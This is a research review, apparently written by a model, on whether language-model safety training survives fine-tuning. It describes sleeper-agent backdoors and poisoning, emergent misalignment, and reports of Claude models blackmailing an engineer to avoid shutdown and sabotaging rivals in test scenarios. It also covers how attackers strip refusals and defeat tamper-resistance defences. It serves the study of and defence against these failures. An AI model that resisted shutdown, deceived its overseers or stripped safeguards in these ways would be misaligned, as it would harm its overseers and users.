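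The team tried instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and *adversarial training*, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The backdoors often survived. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained with the deceptive reasoning, even when the team had removed the reasoning text from the training data and kept only the answers. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the hostile sentence on the prompts the team had found, but the models still produced it almost every time the real tag was present. They had apparently learned to recognise their trigger more precisely.

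These backdoors were learned as late as refusals are, and they were a small part of the models' training. The difference is probably in which situations the later training covered. A backdoored model already gives good answers when its trigger is absent, so instruction tuning on good answers has a low loss and changes little. In the kind of reinforcement learning used for Olmo 3, eight equally good answers would all have an advantage of zero and so provide no training signal. Neither method corrects what the model does when the trigger is present. Fine-tuning on harmful requests, by contrast, trains the model in the situations where it refuses, and fine-tuning on obedient answers trains it in similar ones.

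Later experiments narrow the result. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) used news headlines from after a model's training data ended as the trigger. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors effectively but worked poorly against simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model tested. A trigger that the model has to infer from a headline is less sharply defined than a fixed tag, which may make it harder for the model to keep its normal and backdoored behaviours separate.

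*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted backdoors during pretraining, in models of up to 7 billion weights. With 0.1% of the pretraining data altered, three of four kinds of unwanted behaviour measurably survived post-training. Safety training overwrote the fourth, a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. This result partly fails to replicate *Sleeper Agents*, since the safety data presumably didn't contain the trigger here either. But the data did contain harmful requests, and training the model to refuse them carried over to requests with the trigger attached. Here, a behaviour learned in the earliest stage of training was lost because later training opposed it.

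Unwanted traits that nobody trained in deliberately can also be hard to eliminate. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. It had picked up several odd traits, such as confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. For each of these two traits, deleting some small sets of training examples that seemed responsible did not prevent it, but keeping the prompts and having a different model write the answers did. The traits had come largely from the model that wrote the original answers, much as Olmo's Think model may have picked up DeepSeek R1's lapses along with its refusals. The experiments changed the data before training, so they show that late-learned traits can be hard to prevent, but not how long those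 traits would survive further training.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change far more than its data seems to cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning hostile to people or otherwise opposed to what its developers intended. In some, the model claimed that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice in response to harmless requests. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. In a later version of the work, with stronger models, the rate was as high as 50%.

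Two control experiments suggest why this happened. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The effect therefore came from the implication that the assistant was secretly harming the user, not from the flaws themselves.

Emergent misalignment differs from losing refusals. Betley and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It complied much more often but seldom gave hostile answers to innocent questions. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model can harm people who didn't ask for anything harmful, and a low harmful-response rate wouldn't reveal this.

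According to the leading explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of author in pretraining, and post-training makes it favour one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on covertly harmful answers then makes the model favour a worse character, or *persona*. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies that support this view. One of them, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), found a direction in GPT-4o's internal state that activated strongly on pretraining text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the signal along that direction made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less misaligned.

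A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the change could spread. Suppose the model is a mixture of two authors, one helpful and one malicious, and the odds that the malicious one is writing start at 1 to 1,000. If the malicious author writes a covertly flawed program half the time and the helpful one only 1% of the time, each flawed program multiplies those odds by 50. After two programs the odds are 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%, and the malicious author answers questions about philosophy and medicine as well as code. This is only an analogy, because real training adjusts weights in tiny steps and needed thousands of examples.

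A model could, in principle, learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that the models it tested learned to be broadly bad more easily than to give bad answers in one domain only. Training the narrow behaviour required an extra penalty on changes elsewhere. The general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to small changes in the weights.

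Yet emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, even though it spread widely. In the persona study, a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. The sleeper agents' bad behaviour was hard to remove, although it was confined to a narrow set of prompts. How broadly a behaviour spreads is therefore separate from how durable it is. In Qi's earlier experiment, training on ten examples also removed refusals for requests outside the training data. A method that makes safe behaviour carry over to new situations may therefore do nothing to protect it from further training.

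### The cost of removal and the cost of repair

If late training is easy to overwrite, repairing a model should be as easy as damaging it. The reweighting formula suggests the same, since reversing the reward moves the odds of a refusal back. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared damage and repair in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They tested six training methods on chat models from the Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They measured safety with 1,900 harmful questions and a majority vote of three judge models.

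The method that needed the least data made three of the four models much less safe with just 13 harmful examples, one for each category of harm. Gemma 2 resisted most of the methods even with 390 examples, and only one preference-training method worked well on it. Zhang and colleagues don't know why, because the companies haven't published their safety data. The models lost little general ability. They averaged 74.7 on four standard tests beforehand and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterwards, depending on the method.

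Repair was less satisfactory. The team trained damaged versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on two public preference datasets, with 500 and 950 examples. The larger set, which also covered more kinds of harm, worked better. DPO restored the most safety overall, but it noticeably lowered Llama's scores on the general tests. In some cases, repair training made versions of Gemma 2 that had resisted the original attack less safe.

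Zhang and colleagues trace the difference between removing and repairing safety to the data. Someone removing safety can contrast harmful answers with refusals that are all similar, which gives the model a clear and consistent signal. Repair data often contrasts a bad answer with one that is only less bad, and its safe answers vary widely. Removing safety is also an easier goal, because the model only has to comply, while a repaired model has to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

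These results don't show how many repair examples are needed to undo a given amount of damage. The team varied the number of harmful examples to find how few would work, but fixed the size of the repair sets, so 950 may not be the minimum needed to undo the damage from 13. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful-response rate back to zero, though that was after benign fine-tuning and not a deliberate attack. The quality of the repair data may also matter, because preference data with the flaws that Kumar and colleagues found would make repair look harder than it has to be.

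Removal and repair also did not simply overwrite each other. When the team alternated them on Llama 3.1 for five rounds, each repair left the model slightly less safe than the previous one had, and each removal left it slightly less unsafe. The model's general ability also declined modestly.

### Reasons instead of refusals

Refusing is a fairly shallow behaviour to learn, since a few opening words are often enough to produce a refusal. Some developers now try to teach a model why it should act in a certain way, hoping this will hold up better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a failure they had found in earlier Claude models. In fictional scenarios where Claude worked as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime.

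The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation, but the rate of misconduct barely fell. They then generated new answers in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning to the user. Finally, they tried a dataset in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Training tokens | Misconduct, average of three tests |
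|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More data with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of scenarios and much less like the test, yet it worked just as well. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of Claude's behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test can fix a model's behaviour on the test without improving it much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original scenarios, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

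The reasons given in the answers may not account for all of the improvement. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so training on answers to the same kind of dilemma helped little unless the answers were also better. Rewriting could improve an answer in ways other than explaining the reasons more clearly.

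Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from gaps in the safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, and in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct was partly tied to the name. Even after training on the constitution, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

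Character training also has limits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the advice experiment, which was notable because it generalized so well when most of the other data hadn't. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that the same alignment training could lead to different values depending on which documents the model had been trained on earlier.

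All of this concerns breadth. Kutasov's team tested durability only by checking whether the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model. They lasted, and the model kept improving. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training and did not test whether the improvements would survive training that pushed against them.

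Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI come closer to a hostile test. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. It did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations, and scored 9.1 points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Even when the added conversations were all about health, the model did better on tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks.

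They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. It resisted somewhat better than a comparison model on health questions and much better on everything else, so the earlier training mainly limited how far the damage spread. We would expect this pattern if emergent misalignment is a change of persona and the earlier training had established a good persona more firmly.

However, the comparison model in this experiment had received no reinforcement learning. Any reinforcement learning, on any subject, might have made the model harder to change, so Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Their test of hostile prompts used a fairer comparison, with equal training on both sides, and the model with the extra traits was still harder to push into bad behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results, including the resistance to hostile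 prompts, on one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B. The effects were much weaker on other models. The two researchers suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

None of these experiments directly compares how easily character and refusals are undone. A direct test would need two copies of one model, one trained to refuse and the other trained on the reasons for refusing, that initially give harmful responses equally often. Researchers would then train both on the same harmful examples, in increasing numbers. If behaviours are fragile because later training contradicts them, the copy trained on reasons should lose its refusals almost as quickly as the other, because the harmful examples contradict both kinds of training. It might still behave better in situations the examples don't cover, as OpenAI's model did.

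## Can safety training be made to survive later fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals by accident or on purpose. Researchers have made real progress on helping companies avoid removing them accidentally, but much less on stopping attackers from removing them deliberately.

A company that fine-tunes a model, or a service that does it for them, can use a protective training method, such as the loss that protects an answer's early tokens. An attacker who holds the weights will leave it out. A defence for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights at release, and the developer can't repair it afterwards. An attacker can also fine-tune repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If a safeguard survives 80% of fine-tuning runs, a company that fine-tunes once will probably keep it, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of removing it at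 least once (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).

### Protecting ordinary fine-tuning

The simplest protection is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, so that the model trains on refusals as well as the new task. In a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues found that adding 100 safe examples to harmful fine-tuning data cut the harmful-response rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

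In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues treated the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and borrowed methods from *continual learning*, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks. They trained a Llama 2 base model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that only looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on maths, code or film reviews.

The method that worked best overall, *dark experience replay*, stores a few hundred harmful requests together with the safety-trained model's *logits*, its raw scores for every possible token. Fine-tuning then minimises

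$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{user}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's current logits for a stored request $x$, $z$ is the stored logits, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the stored requests. Each stored request constrains the model more than an ordinary refusal example does, because its logits record how the safety-trained model rated every possible next token, while the ordinary example contains only the correct one.

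*Learning without forgetting* keeps the model's final internal state on the customer's own data close to that of the safety-trained model, so it needs no stored requests. *Gradient projection* checks each update against some stored safety examples and removes the part that would raise the loss on them.

The table shows the results for maths. The last three columns are for models fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful, and the final column shows their refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

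| Method | Harmful-response rate, clean data | Harmful-response rate, 10% harmful data | Maths score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Mixing in safety examples | Not tested | 5.8% | 21.4% | Not tested |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 16.6% | 20.6% | Not tested |

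Simply mixing in safety examples gave most of the protection. It worked much better here than in the GPT-3.5 experiment, though the models, data and judges all differed. Replay did slightly better and also worked on Mistral and Gemma models, but it made over-refusal much worse. One likely reason is that the stored examples were all refusals. Also storing some of the harmless lookalikes might help.

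On each of the three tasks, the table lists the same harmful-response rate for learning without forgetting with clean data as with partly harmful data. This may be a copying error, so the method may not be the best compromise, as it appears to be in the table. When 20% of the maths data was harmful, its harmful-response rate jumped to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay.

Another method used Fisher information to keep the weights that matter most for safety close to their old values. It left the rate at 44.8% after clean maths training, and cut the model's score on programming problems from 20.7% to 8.5%. This fits the earlier finding that freezing safety-critical weights helped only when fine-tuning was slight.

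A customer may have no safety examples to mix in, so *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* selects from the customer's own examples. It uses the length of each example's gradient to measure how strongly the example would change the weights, and trains only on the 20% of each batch closest to the median. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, where an assistant would normally write more. This fits the earlier evidence that answers in an unfamiliar style do more damage.

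The researchers trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn and averaged the results over the four stages:

| Model | Harmful-response rate, all data | Random fifth | Selected fifth | Change in average task score, all data to selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | +1.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | +3.9 points |

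Between a fifth and a half of the improvement came from training on less data, since choosing examples at random also helped. Selection barely reduced task performance, but it took 51% more computation. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered the harmful-response rates further, to 13.3% for Llama, but reduced task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Llama's rate varied widely between stages, so its average is a poor guide to the model's safety after any one stage.

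### Building resistance into the weights

Research on open-weight models aims for *tamper resistance*, meaning that a safeguard withstands a lot of deliberate further training before it fails. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, define the aim as making the attacker's shortest route to success as long as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min\{\,t : g(\theta_t) > \varphi\,\}$$

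Here $\theta_t$ is the released model after $t$ steps of hostile training, $g$ measures how harmful it is, and $\varphi$ is the level at which the attack counts as a success.

Their method, *representation noising*, starts from the view that ordinary safety training only suppresses harmful knowledge. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}} - \beta L_{\text{harmful}}$$

$L_{\text{harmless}}$ keeps the model good at harmless text. $L_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the model's internal states on harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it scrambles those states in every layer. The minus sign before $L_{\text{harmful}}$ makes harmful answers less probable. If this works, an attacker has little left to recover. In the team's own tests on Llama 2's chat version, the average harmfulness score (on a scale from 0 to 1) stayed at or below 0.13 after training on up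 to 10,000 harmful examples, while the undefended model reached 0.74. Giving the model more ordinary safety training instead didn't help.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, build the attack into training. Their method, TAR, first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. It then fine-tunes a copy on harmful data for 64 steps, measures how the attacked copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. Over many rounds it minimises

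$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy is still safe, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the original model is still useful, and the two constants set how much each loss counts. TAR calculates which weight changes would make the attacked copy safer and applies them to the original model, because working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computation.

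TAR's main application was to restrict knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. Multiple-choice questions tested related expert knowledge, with guessing expected to score 25%. The undefended model got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right. The model with TAR averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of attack, while models with four other defences scored between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It protected refusals much less well. After attack, the model with TAR gave harmful responses 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary assistant.

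*Circuit breakers*, also from 2024, push the model's internal state on harmful text at right angles to what it was before, so that the model can't continue a harmful answer normally. They were a defence against jailbreaks and did badly against fine-tuning. In the tests by Tamirisa's team, the protected model's rate after attack was 84.8%, higher than with no added defence.

### Repeating the attacks

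*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested representation noising and TAR using the released models and the original code. The representation noising code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. The researchers shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as ordinary Llama 2.

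Researchers repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, including two that the TAR paper had reported as complete failures. For each attack, the best of five runs brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back above 60%. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate but unrepresentative. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current version claims hundreds.

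Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks had failed. Hostile training on the TAR model began with very large weight changes, which apparently damaged the model before it could learn anything. In runs without this unstable start, the protection largely disappeared. Tamirisa's team had seen a similar problem during development. When they trained TAR only to raise the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again. They switched to a different measure to prevent this, but evidently didn't remove the problem entirely.

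The side effects were worse than the original tests had suggested. The TAR model's score on school maths fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered basic biology questions with nonsense. It also complied with 18.8% of harmful requests on other subjects, up from 4.3%, so protecting one kind of safeguard had weakened another.

### Comparisons on equal terms

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering, an automatic search tried 40 variants and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general exam. This limit excludes models that no longer refuse but are too damaged to be much use. Without the limit, one Qwen model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

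Every model's worst score for harmfulness was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Undefended Llama 3 8B reached 0.88. TAR lowered that by 0.12, the largest improvement among five published defended versions, one of which used circuit breakers. But even before any attack, the TAR version got only 18% on the exam, compared with 45% for ordinary Llama. The team also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

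Whether a defence appears to work depends heavily on how much effort the attacker is assumed to make. Hossain's team also ran a weaker attack, a short run with only 2% harmful data. Booster, a defence that simulates harmful training much as TAR does, reduced Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack raised the score to at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and TAR in that comparison.

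*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures how a model changes during an attack, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. It tests the model every 100 steps, multiplies its safety by its general ability, and averages the products over the attack. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states during training to make it more robust, scored 0.321. The circuit-breaker version scored 0.297 and TAR scored 0.145.

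An undefended Llama model scored 0.316, so latent adversarial training made no clear difference, especially since each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model was a slightly newer version. TAR's high safety rating is also misleading. The TAR model got 91.7% of the hazardous-knowledge questions wrong, while random guessing would get only about 75% wrong, so the model was apparently failing to give usable answers.

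### What a budget leaves out

A defence that raises the attacker's costs can still be worthwhile, but only if it raises them enough to deter attacks. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in a 2025 study probably cost about $200. The study had removed dangerous knowledge from the training text of fairly small models, and the essay's author knew of no rigorous research on how the number of steps an attacker needs changes with model size. Whether any of these defences is useful for a frontier model could depend on that relationship.

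Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly what a safeguard withstands, as makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies that a safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a language model would have to specify which methods the attacker may use, how much training they may do and how many attempts they get. The method matters, since TAR was less reliable when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights.

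An attacker may also edit out the refusal direction instead of training the model. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tries to make that direction harder to find. The method replaces the main refusal signals in many layers with small random stand-ins, called *aliases*, and adjusts the parts of the network that use them so that the model still refuses. It replaces only one signal per layer in Llama 3 8B and four in Gemma 2 9B, so it disguises the refusal signals more than it spreads them out.

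Truong measured refusal with a score that rises as a model becomes more likely to refuse. After the usual edit, Llama scored 7.8 with the aliases and 5.7 without them, compared with 10.0 for the unedited model. Its ability hardly changed. Gemma's score improved from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below its original 7.1, and its maths score fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. The method is useless if the original weights are already public. It may also have a deeper limit. The model has to be able to read the aliases to refuse, so the information an attacker needs must still be somewhere in the network.

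*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resisting harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves have cheaper options. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and another fine-tuning defence against methods that involve no fine-tuning. Harmful-response rates reached between 16% and 96%, which they attribute to harmful knowledge the defences had left in the models.

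## Does it help to build safety in during pretraining?

If a defence leaves harmful knowledge in a model, an attacker can usually recover it. Developers might do better to act during pretraining, before the model has the knowledge. One strategy is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text, so that even a model that refuses nothing can give a wrongdoer little help. The other is to add text that makes good behaviour more likely. So far, the evidence is considerably better for the first strategy.

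### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models with ordinary knowledge of biology but no knowledge related to biological weapons. They filtered the pretraining documents in two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 specialist documents, and a program let through every pretraining document that contained fewer than two of these terms. This cleared about 92% of them. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was about the dangerous subject or only shared some of its vocabulary. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

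The team pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got unfiltered text. For another, a "strong" filter removed every document flagged by the word list, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it kept the flagged documents that the classifier classified as harmless. These were nearly half of the flagged documents, so it removed only 5.0%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

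O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on expert biology. The knowledge it tests is fairly harmless but tends to go with dangerous expertise. The original set is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a test of 1,076 questions in which they compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer, without ever showing it the options side by side. They measured general ability with the MMLU exam, excluding its biology subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

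The filtered models scored at chance when the test did not show the answer options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models protected with circuit breakers after pretraining. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The difference was larger when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted better than those with circuit breakers. Safeguards added by post-training had usually failed within several hundred steps, so the team describes the improvement as more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also quickly broke the circuit breakers, because harmless text can uncover knowledge a model already has. The filtered models' scores didn't change, because the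 articles couldn't supply facts those models had never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run a few thousand. They argue that good training data may be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breakers mostly prevented this, so the two defences worked better together than separately. No combination held up when the team fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question. This weakness matters for AI agents that can search the web, although a person who can find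 the right paper could also read it without a model's help.

Much of the missing knowledge also has good uses, such as in vaccine research. The model can still use this knowledge when someone supplies it, which is a weakness for safety but could be useful here if the model is closed. The developer could give only trusted researchers a database to use with the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the midtraining text. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

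### Unlearning and relearning

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal states for text about the unwanted subject towards a random vector while keeping its states for other text the same. Right afterwards, the model does badly on questions about the subject.

However, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models fully recovered the knowledge after fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples, though not on irrelevant ones. Attacks aimed at biology could also restore knowledge about computer security. A few examples can't contain all those facts, let alone facts about another subject, so most of the facts must have stayed in the weights.

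In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering and unlearning in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They also tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a news report on a war contains two sentences about a disease, a document filter has to keep or drop the entire report.

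In the largest models, token filtering was far more effective than document filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods had a greater effect in larger models.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model with tokens removed needed about 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned model, but the one with documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered documents, so the 1.5-fold advantage is the one to compare with its tenfold advantage, and it is much less encouraging.

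Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test and added their own method, *suppression*. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, every 50 steps of pretraining, they made an update that increased the model's loss on some of the removed text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

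| Weights | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

By this measure, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens undid document filtering in the largest model, while the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood about 3,000 times as many. Much of the gap probably arises because the studies measured different things. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of facts. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a short book, too little to contain many of the facts that a filter removed. The loss test therefore probably exaggerates how quickly filtered knowledge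 returns.

The results across model sizes are harder to dismiss. Undoing document filtering took no more tokens in the largest model than in the smallest, although the largest had nine times as many weights. Suppression became harder to undo as the models grew, but even in the best case this took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the pretraining text. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted them to retain.

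Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model. By the $6ND$ approximation, each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train, roughly 1/20,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A much more capable model might infer some of the filtered-out facts from the chemistry and biology left in its training data, or learn them faster from a few papers.

The reason for the resistance is also disputed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and argue that missing information alone does not explain the models' slower recovery.

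### Recognising an unfamiliar harm

A model pretrained without text about a danger may fail to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often. The model pretrained without medical documents learned the task badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

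They suggest that the token-filtered model only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. That would explain why filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse everything medical, but would struggle to set different rules for different branches of medicine.

This wouldn't work for threats or abuse, which consist of ordinary words. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied broader kinds of harm in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models with 1.7 billion weights. They used the refusal dialogues from *Safety Pretraining*, along with harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. Some models trained on this material from the start of pretraining. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens before the material was introduced,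 and one group trained only on safe text throughout.

With ordinary sampling, the models that trained only on safe text were the least safe base models, and those that began the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. Starting early worked better when the researchers used a search procedure that discards continuations the model classifies as harmful. The timing made little difference to general ability, with average scores on seven tests ranging only from 35.6% to 37.2%.

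To reconcile these findings, O'Brien and colleagues propose that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and that a model can't easily reconstruct it without them. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests, they suggest, need no special knowledge, so filtering does little to prevent them, and some exposure may help a model recognise what to avoid. The team also tested another group's models, which had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

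### Stories about well-behaved AI

Adding text might produce good conduct even if leaving text out doesn't. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues made an early attempt to build human preferences into pretraining. They marked text with control sequences so that a model could learn from undesirable passages but treat them differently from the rest. Sam and colleagues report that, in models with about 100 million weights, pretraining with preferences led to less toxic output than fine-tuning did.

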